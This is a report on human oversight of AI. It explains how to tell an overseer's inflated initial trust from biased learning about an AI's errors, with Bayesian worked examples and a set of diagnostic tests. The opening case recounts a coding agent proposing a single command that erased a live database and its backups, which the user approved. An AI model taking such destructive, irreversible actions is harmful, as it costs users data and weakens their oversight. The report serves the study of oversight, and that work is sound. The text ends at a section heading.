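# How to Tell Inflated Initial Trust from Biased Learning in People Who Oversee AI

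## What an overseer believes about an AI, and the two faults in question

In human oversight of AI, a person called the *overseer* checks what an AI system produces or is about to do, and stops or corrects it when it is wrong. The overseer might be a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands or a doctor who reviews an AI's reading of a scan. Overseers let many errors through, and two of the possible explanations concern what they believe about the AI. They may start with too high an opinion of it, or they may start with a reasonable opinion and not lower it enough when they see the AI make mistakes. Either fault can lead to the same bad approval, but the remedies differ.

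### One approval, told twice

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new site with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform tracks everything it manages in a "state" file. His new laptop lacked that file, so the agent began to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. He stopped it and told it to delete only the new ones, and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the laptop, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder, which added the live site to the resources Terraform managed. The agent then proposed deleting everything with one command instead of piece by piece. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run. The command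 erased the live database and its backups, and Amazon's support staff needed a day to recover a copy.

Suppose the cause was an inflated starting belief. Because the agent had written good code for him, Grigorev started out convinced that it almost never proposed harmful commands. It was less accurate than he thought on deletions in a live system. When it proposed deleting everything at once, he saw no reason to ask again what would be deleted. He learned from experience properly, but he had little experience of the agent on this task.

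Now suppose that he began with a roughly accurate idea of how often the agent gets such things wrong, and that biased learning was the cause. The agent started to build a hundred things he did not want. Someone who weighed that episode properly would have thought less of the agent afterwards and asked for a fresh list when it proposed the single command. He blamed the new laptop (with some reason, since the missing file was his own mistake), and his opinion of the agent did not change.

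Both versions are conjecture. Grigorev spoke of overconfidence in his own Terraform skills, and he did not know that the state file had changed. According to Fortune (2026), he also wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent", which describes what he did and is consistent with either version of what he believed.

Approvals of this kind are common. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one harmless permission request. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command, and the other 910 approved it. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than they would at work. Anthropic also published the figure to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even allowing for this, the high approval rate still needs explaining.

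### Belief, trust and reliance

Each of those 910 approvals was a *miss*, meaning that the overseer could have stopped an AI error but let it through. To explain why a miss happened, we have to distinguish three things that people conflate in everyday speech.

The overseer's *belief about accuracy* is an estimate of how often the AI is right on the task at hand. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) measured it in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* by asking people, after each piece of automated advice, how likely the next piece was to be correct. *Trust* is broader. Most researchers follow Lee and See's *Trust in automation* in defining it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual stands to lose something. *Reliance* is behaviour, and here it means acting on the AI's output without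 checking it.

In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may distrust an AI but approve its output anyway because a deadline is near. Trust and reliance tend to rise and fall together, but *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that the strength of this relationship varies widely. A count of approvals is therefore a poor measure of belief. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Some of them presumably click without reading, while others may correctly believe that nearly all such requests are harmless.

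Trust is well *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this *overtrust*. They add the condition of functional specificity, which means that trust should match the system's ability at each function. An agent may write web pages well but handle deletions badly. A person with one overall opinion of it will then overtrust it on deletions, even if that opinion is correct on average. So in this report, an *inflated starting belief* always means a belief higher than the AI's real accuracy on the particular task.

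Much of this vocabulary comes from research on older machines. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, treat AI as a more sophisticated form of automation and argue that the earlier findings still apply, although AI also has to make decisions in new situations. That seems right for the basic concepts but less certain for particular numbers, since a navigation system does one job and a present-day agent does hundreds.

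### The three layers of trust

Researchers usually divide trust in automation into three layers, following a review by Hoff and Bashir. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust automated systems. *Situational trust* depends on circumstances, such as the difficulty of the task or the operator's workload and mood. *Learned trust* is based on what the person knows about the particular system, and it has two parts. *Initial* learned trust is what a person brings to the first encounter, based on the system's reputation and other information, and *dynamic* learned trust develops during use.

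This division matches the two faults fairly well. An overseer's *starting belief*, or *prior*, is the part of initial learned trust that concerns accuracy. Dispositional trust influences it, especially when the overseer knows little about the system. *Updating*, the change in belief after the overseer sees the AI succeed or fail, turns initial learned trust into dynamic learned trust. Situational trust corresponds to neither. It can shift within minutes for reasons unrelated to the AI's record, so anyone measuring starting belief or updating has to keep the circumstances steady.

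In *More Than a Feeling*, Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021) had a humanoid household robot approach people twice and asked about their trust along the way. Their results favoured treating dispositional, initial and dynamic trust as distinct but connected layers. According to Lee and See, a person's propensity to trust influences both their initial level of trust and how they interpret new information. One trait could therefore underlie both faults, which makes it hard to tell them apart with a personality questionnaire. Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026) met the same difficulty in *Remotely seeing is believing*, when they showed about 80 people videos of automated systems that performed well or badly. They measured dispositional trust before the videos to separate what people brought with them from what the videos changed.

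A trusting disposition doesn't necessarily make someone a bad overseer, either. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability was constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though this still needs to be investigated. If so, people who start with high trust need not be poor at updating it.

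### Belief as a count of successes and failures

Judging whether someone's updating is biased requires a standard for how far a belief should move, and Bayes' rule provides one. The overseer gives each accuracy the AI might have, from 0 to 1, a weight according to how plausible it seems. After each outcome, the overseer multiplies every weight by the probability that an AI of that accuracy would have produced that outcome, then rescales the weights so that they again sum to one. The resulting belief is the *Bayesian benchmark*.

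For an AI that is either right or wrong each time, the whole procedure reduces to counting successes and failures. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, a curve over the possible accuracies that is set by two numbers, *a* and *b*. It gives an accuracy *p* a weight proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1). An AI of accuracy *p* fails with probability 1−*p*, so a failure multiplies the weight by 1−*p*, which adds one to *b*. Likewise, a success adds one to *a*. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, a model of trust between people and robots, accordingly read the two numbers as positive and negative experiences, and their starting values as experience from before the first interaction. The overseer need not have had any such experience, because the starting values are imagined outcomes that represent how good the overseer expects the AI to be and how firmly. The expected accuracy is the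 mean, *a*/(*a*+*b*).

An overseer might start with a belief equivalent to having seen the AI succeed 8 times and fail twice, which gives a mean of 8/10, or 0.80. If the AI then fails once, the mean drops to 8/11, or about 0.73. A second overseer who starts with the equivalent of 80 successes and 20 failures would also say the AI is 80% accurate, but the same failure would lower that overseer's mean only to 80/101, or about 0.79.

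| Outcomes seen | Starting belief of 8 and 2 | Starting belief of 80 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One success | 9/11 = 0.82 | 81/101 = 0.80 |
| One failure | 8/11 = 0.73 | 80/101 = 0.79 |
| Ten failures | 8/20 = 0.40 | 80/110 = 0.73 |

Ten failures in a row lower the second overseer's trust to the level the first reaches after one. The total number of imagined outcomes, 10 for the first overseer and 100 for the second, is the *strength* of the starting belief. Both overseers follow Bayes' rule exactly, but anyone who saw how little the second one's trust fell after a failure might well suspect a bias. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, similarly criticize research that measures trust only once, usually at the end of an experiment, because two people can report the same trust at one moment while their trust is changing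 in quite different ways.

The table also shows that with a belief of 8 and 2, a failure moves the mean by 0.073 and a success by only 0.018, a quarter as much. This difference is not a bias against the AI, because someone who expects success learns little from another one. A fair-minded overseer with a high opinion of an AI should therefore react more strongly to its failures than to its successes.

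The benchmark assumes that the AI's accuracy stays the same, so an old outcome counts as much as a recent one. Strickland and colleagues point out that real systems change, and that people give recent outcomes extra weight. This extra weight may be sensible if the AI's developer updates it every few weeks.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Updating can depart from the benchmark in several ways. *Conservatism* is updating in the right direction but by too little, for successes and failures alike. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants updated their beliefs about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. *Confirmation bias* is giving less weight to outcomes that contradict the person's current belief, whether that belief is high or low. *Positivity bias* is giving successes more weight than failures whatever the person believes, and *negativity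 bias* is the reverse. An overseer with a high opinion of an AI will discount its failures under either confirmation bias or positivity bias.

Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time and two people oversee it. Anna starts as if she had already seen 80 correct outputs and 20 failures, so her initial belief is inflated and strong, but she counts every outcome fairly. Ben starts as if he had seen 6 correct outputs and 4 failures, which matches the AI's true accuracy, but he counts only every second failure. After 50 outputs, 30 of them correct, Anna's estimate of the AI's accuracy is 110/150, or 0.73, and Ben's is 36/50, or 0.72, so both overrate the AI by about the same amount. After 500 outputs at the same rate, Anna's estimate has fallen to 0.63, while Ben's has risen to 0.75 and will stay near there however many more outputs he sees.

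Anna needs correct information at the start. If her employer tells her the AI's real error rate on this task, and she takes it in, her fault is corrected on the first day. The employer could also give the job to someone whose expectations are closer to the truth. The same briefing wouldn't help Ben, because he already believed the right figure when he began. He needs training in how to weigh failures, or feedback that makes them hard to discount, such as a running tally of the AI's errors. Choosing the wrong remedy wastes money and can leave the employer believing the problem is fixed when it isn't.

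Many overseers may have both faults. Others have neither and still miss errors because they are tired or hurried, or cannot recognise an error when they look at it. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue could produce that decline, but so could correct updating. An overseer whose initial trust is equivalent to having seen 8 harmless requests and 2 dangerous ones, and who then sees 50 harmless requests, ought to believe that 58 in 60, or 97%, are harmless.

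## Checking that missed errors come from beliefs about the AI

We have to rule out other causes of missed errors before we can tell whether an overseer started with too much trust in the AI or learns badly from its failures. The tests for this need little more than a set of AI outputs whose errors are already known.

### When high trust is correct

Suppose an AI gets 995 of every 1,000 outputs right, and its overseer expects that accuracy. If she approves everything, she will miss five errors per thousand outputs, and one of them may be serious. Her trust is high but correct. She shows neither inflated initial trust nor biased learning, because both lead an overseer to expect fewer errors than the AI makes. People can easily forget this after an accident, when they focus on the one bad approval.

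The tester therefore needs to know the AI's real error rate on the task. If someone checks *k* outputs and finds no errors, the highest error rate that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) is 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), or roughly 3/*k* (Lijo, 2026, *Counting the Bandages*). Showing that an AI errs less than 1% of the time means checking about 300 outputs and finding no errors. After 30 outputs without an error, the rate could still be nearly 10%, so an employer who has checked only 30 can't tell whether an overseer who expects 98% accuracy is overconfident.

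### Errors the overseer cannot find

Overseers can only stop errors they recognise. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python used an AI coding agent to do six short programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that visibly failed in two others. In the remaining two, its code had a "silent" defect but still passed the automatic check that participants had to run before finishing. The researchers had warned them that this check covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results and missed it in the other 43.

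Lack of checking was rarely the reason participants missed the error. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than the compulsory check. Dissanayake and colleagues used logs and messages to trace where each of the 43 unsuccessful attempts went wrong.

| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
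| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without seeing what it meant | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but a test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Even someone who distrusts the agent has to work out what could go wrong in this particular function to think of the refund test.

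Skill seems to have affected how many silent defects people fixed. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They ran extra checks about as often as before, but aimed them better and understood the results more often. Some may also have trusted the agent less by then.

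In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings don't establish overtrust in the agent, because the question was about participants' own final solution, and people who had fixed the defect were only slightly more confident. The researchers did not ask how accurate participants expected the agent to be, so the 23 general checks are ambiguous. A person may rerun the supplied example because they can't think of a better test, or because they believe the agent is nearly always right and a quick look is enough. Only the four defects that participants recognised but failed to fix are clearly unrelated to trust.

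Working developers rely on similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 of them, 12 from one large technology company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Participants often treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or judged the agent's plan instead of its code. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Dhanorkar and colleagues call this "trust by necessity". Such developers, like evaluators who defer to an AI when they do not know the answer, may have no firm opinion of the AI's accuracy. Experts miss errors too. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that the researchers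 had planted.

When people miss some kinds of error much more often than others, the cause may not be their beliefs about the AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in another. They worked with the same agent on tasks of a similar size, so their opinion of it is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The quick test is to give the overseer outputs with errors like the ones they missed, tell them that each output contains an error, and allow the usual time and tools. Because they know each output is wrong, trust in the AI can't explain a failure to find the error. If they still can't find it, they lack either the skill or a suitable check.

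### Tiredness and rare errors

Someone who can find an error may still overlook it because their attention drifts. Misses then become more common as a shift goes on, and include errors the person would normally spot at a glance. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers could reflect either drifting attention or correct learning. A break can help separate the two, because rest restores attention without providing any information about the AI. If an overseer catches more errors after a break, fatigue probably caused the earlier decline.

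Alertness can also rise and fall faster than belief should. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Correct updating would not produce this drop. If an overseer starts with a belief equivalent to 8 successes and 2 failures, a success straight after a failure raises the expected accuracy only from 0.73 to 0.75. It seems more likely that the failure made people more alert for a few minutes. However, the second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

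Even alert people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. The effect has proved hard to eliminate, and it also affects trained radiologists and airport security staff, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

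To explain this effect, researchers distinguish a person's *sensitivity*, or how well they can tell a target from something harmless, from their *criterion*, or how much evidence they want before they call something a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that rarity mainly shifts the criterion, so people see targets as well as before but want more evidence. On a leading account, they may also stop searching sooner. Feedback after every case tends to strengthen the effect because it keeps confirming that targets are rare. Similarly, the fewer errors an AI makes, the more evidence its overseer is likely to want before objecting.

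The low-prevalence effect is hard to separate from inflated trust, because the effect depends on expecting few targets, and a person who trusts an AI expects few errors. To separate them, we need to know whether the overseer expects *fewer errors than there are*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. In one condition 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the experimenters told the students so before each block. The students still missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking a majority vote of seven students increased the share missed, because the average student was wrong about a cancerous cell more often than right.

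Some of this is sensible, because if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and nine in ten cells are healthy, "healthy" is the better guess for an ambiguous cell. But in most oversight a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, so a criterion that minimises the total number of mistakes lets too many errors through.

As a quick test, the researcher can ask the overseer how many of the next 100 outputs they expect to be wrong, then announce and run a short block in which half the outputs contain errors. If the estimate was about right and the overseer catches a much larger share of the errors in the block, they probably missed the earlier errors because errors were rare. The improvement alone doesn't show this, because the announcement would also correct an inflated belief about the AI.

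### Checks that cost more than they save

An overseer may skip a check because it isn't worth doing. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, a check finds 80% of its errors, and an error that gets through costs 1,000. On average, a check saves

0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8.

If checking takes time and effort worth 10, the overseer loses 2 on average by checking. A rational overseer with a correct belief about the AI will skip the check and miss the one output in a hundred that is wrong.

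The same calculation shows when a false belief causes misses. The check is worth doing once the error rate exceeds 10/(0.8 × 1,000), or 1.25%. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time but the overseer believes 1%, the check is worth 40 but seems to be worth only 8, so the false belief causes the misses. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the overseer believes 0.1%, the belief is still inflated, but it doesn't cause the misses, because the check wouldn't be worth doing even if the overseer knew the true rate.

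Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a fuller model in which a worker can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. The worker picks the option that best balances success against effort. They prove that a slight difference in how well two workers find errors can lead one to check carefully and the other not to check at all, even though both hold correct beliefs about the AI. An abrupt end to checking is therefore weak evidence that trust has changed.

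They also assume, plausibly, that the employer loses more from an error than the overseer does. With a 5% error rate in the example above, the check is worth 40 to the employer. An overseer who bears only a tenth of the loss gains 4 from the check, and so has good reason to skip it and save the 10. The employer may call this complacency, but it results from the overseer's incentives.

Checking is also less worthwhile for someone who lacks the skill to catch errors. As an illustration, Huang and colleagues fitted their model to 38 cases that one clinician had diagnosed both with and without an AI. The clinician spent about a third less time per case with the AI and, by their estimate, caught only about 9% of its errors. At that detection rate, the check in the first example is worth 0.9 instead of 8.

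Letting the worker overestimate the AI made unchecked delegation more common, so an inflated belief and a check that isn't worth making lead to the same behaviour. Lijo makes this point about an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that the AI handled badly. Consultants with the AI finished faster than those without it and were more often wrong. They may have trusted the AI too much or felt that little was at stake. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* gave low stakes as the reason for a lack of effort: "For a high-stakes task, I would check more."

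Lijo suggests telling these explanations apart by varying the stakes or by telling people the AI's error rate on the task. Stating the error rate is simpler. Someone who already believed the right figure has no reason to behave differently, while someone who overestimated the AI's accuracy should start checking if the true error rate is high enough to make checking worthwhile. Lijo tried a version of this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs. When he told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may respond less clearly to being told an error rate.

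### Outcomes the overseer never sees

Under *selective feedback*, an overseer finds out whether the AI was right only in some cases, depending on what the overseer did. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a decision-maker who supervises a machine, such as a doctor whose machine recommends for or against a biopsy. The doctor forms her own view of each patient and has some degree of belief that the machine is better than she is. When they disagree, she follows the machine if that belief is strong enough, and otherwise follows her own judgement. Only a biopsy shows whether the machine was right. If she performs one, she updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, her belief doesn't change.

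De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this can go wrong in two ways. Suppose first that the machine is better than the doctor and the disease is rare. While she follows the machine, she learns whether a patient has the disease only when it recommends a biopsy. Many of these patients turn out to be healthy, and each false alarm lowers her opinion of the machine, while its many correct all-clears do nothing to raise it. Eventually she goes back to her own judgement. The biopsies she then orders also reveal some of the machine's correct all-clears, so her opinion of it recovers and the cycle repeats forever.

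Now suppose the machine is worse than the doctor and the disease is common. Most of the biopsies it recommends find disease, which raises her opinion of it. The sick patients it wrongly clears never have a biopsy, so she doesn't hear about them. She may end up convinced that the machine is better than she is.

ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, presented the result as a reason people override good algorithms. The case where the machine is inferior matters more for someone investigating missed errors. The work is purely mathematical, but its central assumption holds in much AI oversight. For example, a programmer who approves code without reading it will learn of a fault only if something breaks.

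Suppose an overseer starts out as if she had seen the AI succeed 8 times and fail twice, then approves 500 outputs without checking any. If she learns nothing from unchecked outputs, she will still expect 80% accuracy, whether the AI was right 60% or 99% of the time. If she counts each uneventful approval as a success, she will expect 508/510, or more than 99%. In both cases she has seen none of the AI's failures among these outputs, though she may seem to be ignoring them to an observer who knows there were many. Her belief may well be too high, and it may be causing her to miss errors, but this doesn't show that she gives failures too little weight.

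The quick test is to list the outcomes the overseer saw and use Bayes' rule to calculate what she should believe from those alone. If her belief matches the result, she learned correctly from the evidence she had. The tester can then show her the outcomes of a random sample of the outputs she approved and see whether her belief changes. Showing her these outcomes is also the obvious remedy.

### Mistaking the AI's accuracy for the chance that this answer is right

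An overseer can know exactly how accurate an AI is and still misjudge a particular answer. Suppose an AI screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 20 of them have, and correctly classifies 90% of the sick patients and 90% of the healthy ones. It correctly flags 18 of the 20 sick patients and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 18 of its 116 flags, or about 16%, are correct. An overseer who knows that the AI is 90% accurate, and concludes that each flag has a 90% chance of being right, will accept all 98 false alarms. The AI classifies the other 884 patients as healthy, and is right about 882 of them.

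Ignoring how common something is in this way is called *base-rate neglect*, and Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, argue that it explains many cases of over-reliance. In their version of Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged patient is sick is

(recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

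*Recall* is the share of sick patients that the AI flags, here 0.9. The *base rate* is the share of all patients who are sick, 0.02, and the *false positive rate* is the share of healthy patients that the AI flags, 0.1. The probability that a flagged patient is sick is therefore 0.018/0.116, or 0.16. People go wrong by giving the recall as the answer, or by assuming that a patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy before the AI's result is known. In this example, both mistakes give 0.9.

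The argument is mostly theoretical. In *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2026), the same researchers reanalysed data on forensic decisions and found that the bias may appear in some cases and not others, rather than being a stable habit. A tester should therefore use several cases before deciding that someone has the bias. The researchers add that a more accurate AI could make over-reliance worse, presumably because people then see its overall accuracy as an even better guide to whether each answer is right.

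A sign of this cause is that the overseer's misses are concentrated among answers that are rarely true, such as positive results for a rare disease. You can test for it by asking the overseer how often the AI is right overall and how often it is right when it gives that kind of answer. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered both kinds of question about an AI that recommended either "Over 21" or "Under 21". Participants in two conditions rated its overall accuracy almost identically, at 68% and 67%, but those in the INFO condition rated its accuracy after an "Over 21" recommendation 5.8 percentage points higher than those in the other condition did.

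### The tests in order

1. Measure the AI's error rate on the task, and ask the overseer how many of the next 100 outputs they expect to be wrong. If they expect at least as many errors as the AI makes, their trust is not inflated. The next four steps may still show why they miss errors, but neither of the two faults is to blame.

2. Show the overseer outputs with errors like the ones they missed, and tell them that each output contains an error. If they can't find it with their usual time and tools, they need more skill or a better check.

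3. Compare how many errors they catch before and after a break. If they do much better after it, suspect fatigue. If they expected about the right number of errors and improve only in an announced block where half the outputs are wrong, suspect the low-prevalence effect.

4. Multiply the AI's true error rate by the chance that a check finds an error and by the loss that the overseer personally would bear. If the result is less than the cost of the check, they would skip it even with a correct belief.

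5. Ask how often the AI is right when it gives the kind of answer they wrongly accepted. If this estimate is too high but their estimate of its overall accuracy is correct, suspect base-rate neglect.

6. List the AI failures that the overseer has actually seen. If there are few or none, show them the outcomes of a random sample of their approvals and ask for their estimate again before deciding that they learn badly.

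7. If the overseer has passed every test so far and still expects too few errors, belief is the likely cause. To confirm it, tell some of the overseers in this position the AI's true error rate and see whether they begin to check more and miss less. Don't tell all of them, because the figure will replace the belief that they started with, and the tester still has to measure that belief in the others.

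## Measuring what an overseer believes at the start

After ruling out the other causes of missed errors, the tester should measure what overseers believe before they see the AI work. The tester needs both the level of the belief (how accurate the overseer expects the AI to be) and its strength, because an overseer with a strong starting belief can seem to ignore failures while following Bayes' rule exactly.

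### Asking for the expected accuracy

The simplest way to measure the level is to ask for it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next item right, before seeing any of its answers on that task. The question is about a single output, but the answer gives the mean of a participant's belief about the AI's accuracy. Someone who thinks the AI is equally likely to be 70% or 90% accurate should give the next output an 80% chance of being right.

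When an AI is very accurate, asking overseers how many errors they expect works better than asking how accurate they think it is. Accuracies of 99% and 99.8% look almost the same on a slider, but they mean 10 and 2 errors in every 1,000 outputs.

This question takes a few seconds to answer, so an employer can ask every overseer. It is enough for checking only whether overseers' expectations are too high, but it doesn't measure how strongly they hold those expectations.

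### Asking what one outcome would change

Two more questions measure the strength of the initial belief. The tester first asks the overseer to imagine that the AI's next answer is correct, and to estimate the probability that the following answer would also be correct. The second question is the same, except that the overseer imagines that the next answer is incorrect. Statisticians have used this technique since the 1960s to find out what experts believe, and *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) calls it "hypothetical future samples".

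Suppose the starting belief is equivalent to *a* successes and *b* failures, with a strength of *n* = *a* + *b*. One success would move the mean to (*a*+1)/(*n*+1), and one failure would move it to *a*/(*n*+1). The gap between the two is 1/(*n*+1), so

*n* = 1/gap − 1.

If an overseer answers 0.80 at the start, 0.82 after a correct answer and 0.73 after a wrong one, the gap between the last two is 0.09 and the strength of the starting belief is 1/0.09 − 1, or about 10. That belief is equivalent to having seen 8 successes and 2 failures.

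For a belief with a strength of 100, the gap between the two answers is only about 0.01, which is too small to measure reliably if people answer in whole percentages. For strong beliefs, the tester can instead ask about ten correct answers in a row and ten wrong ones, which makes the gap 10/(*n*+10), where *n* is the strength of the belief. Someone whose belief is equivalent to 80 successes and 20 failures should then answer 0.82 and 0.73, the same figures that the weaker belief gives after a single outcome. The tester could also ask directly how many observed outputs the person's estimate is worth, but most people would probably find that harder to answer.

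### Answers that do not fit together

The tester needs only two answers to work out the two numbers, so the third serves as a check. If the answers are coherent, the starting belief equals the answer after a failure divided by (1 − gap). In the example, 0.73/0.91 is 0.80, as expected. Many sets of answers fail this check.

| At the start | After one correct answer | After one wrong answer | Strength from the gap | Interpretation |
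|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 10 | Coherent |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 19 | The same belief, rounded to the nearest 5% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 4 | The rise implies a strength of 1, the fall a strength of 7 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Unlimited | A fixed belief, or changes too small to report |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | None | The person misread the question or thinks an error is "due" |

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the multi-task experiment, in which 240 people had answered these questions before each of three tasks. Of the 720 sets of answers, 440 were coherent enough to give a strength. The researchers assigned a standard strength of 10 to another 216 and left 64 without one. Replacing the 10 with 5 or 20 barely changed the average rate of updating, so a standard value is acceptable for describing a group. It is not useful for diagnosing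 one overseer, because it assumes the strength that the tester wants to measure.

When an overseer's answers are incoherent, the tester should explain the questions and ask again, preferably about ten outcomes instead of one. If the answers are still incoherent, the stated level may still be usable, but the strength is unknown. The tester can try several strengths, such as 5, 20 and 100, and diagnose biased learning only if the overseer's later beliefs look biased under all of them. Leaving such people out of a study is risky because those who struggle with the questions may also learn differently.

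Even coherent answers are forecasts of how the person would learn, and the formula assumes that those forecasts follow Bayes' rule. An overseer who is slow to learn from any evidence, and knows it, will report a small gap and appear to have a strong starting belief. Forecasts can also overstate learning. Participants in the multi-task experiment updated only about half as much as their own answers implied. The two questions are therefore most useful when the tester then shows the overseer real outcomes and compares the forecast with how much the overseer actually updates.

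### Early bets and checking decisions

A tester who controls the penalties and prices can also use an overseer's choices to estimate what error rate the overseer expects. Suppose the overseer loses 100 points for missing an error and can buy a check that always finds an error if there is one. An overseer who expects 20% of the outputs to be wrong should spend up to 20 points on the check. If they buy it at 15 points and decline it at 25, they probably expect between 15% and 25% of outputs to be wrong.

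A person who dislikes risk may pay more than the check is worth, which makes them seem to trust the AI less than they do. Bets avoid this problem. The tester offers the overseer a choice between two bets with the same prize. The overseer wins the first if the AI's next output is correct, and the second if they draw a winning ticket from a box in which 80 of the 100 tickets win. Anyone who prefers to bet on the AI thinks it is more than 80% accurate, however much they dislike risk. The tester changes the number of winning tickets until the overseer no longer cares which bet they get. Researchers have also used bets to infer what people believed about financial advisers.

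An overseer's decisions reflect their starting belief only until they learn how the AI is doing. If they get feedback after every output, only the first decision reflects that belief, and one yes-or-no choice is very little evidence. The tester can withhold the outcomes of the first ten or so decisions, so that all of them depend on much the same belief.

When feedback starts at once, researchers fit a model that estimates the starting belief and the learning together. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to judge which of two policies was better for an imaginary planet. Participants saw which policy each of five experts at a news station endorsed, stated their confidence, and then learned the right answer. Some stations' experts were usually right, some guessed and some were usually wrong. The fitted starting belief averaged 0.60, which indicates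 mild trust, since 0.50 would mean that an expert was no better than a coin toss. A separate setting captured whether people learned faster from evidence that a station was helpful or from evidence that it was not, and on average there was no significant difference. However, the model had nine adjustable settings, and an error in one can distort the others. The stations were also fictional, so participants had no experience of them, whereas most overseers have used some AI before.

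Models of this kind do not always produce a number the tester can use. In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023), 245 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was right in 15 of 20 cases. The researchers used each person's decisions to accept or reject the advice to infer which of three trust states that person had started in. These states helped predict what people would do next, but they are categories, not percentages, so the tester can't compare them with the AI's 75% accuracy to tell whether a person's trust was too high.

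Bets and checking decisions are worth the extra effort when overseers have a reason to misstate what they believe. Asking people how often they would check is not a substitute for observing how often they do. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted they would use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, but those who did the tasks used it on 47%.

### Questionnaires about automation

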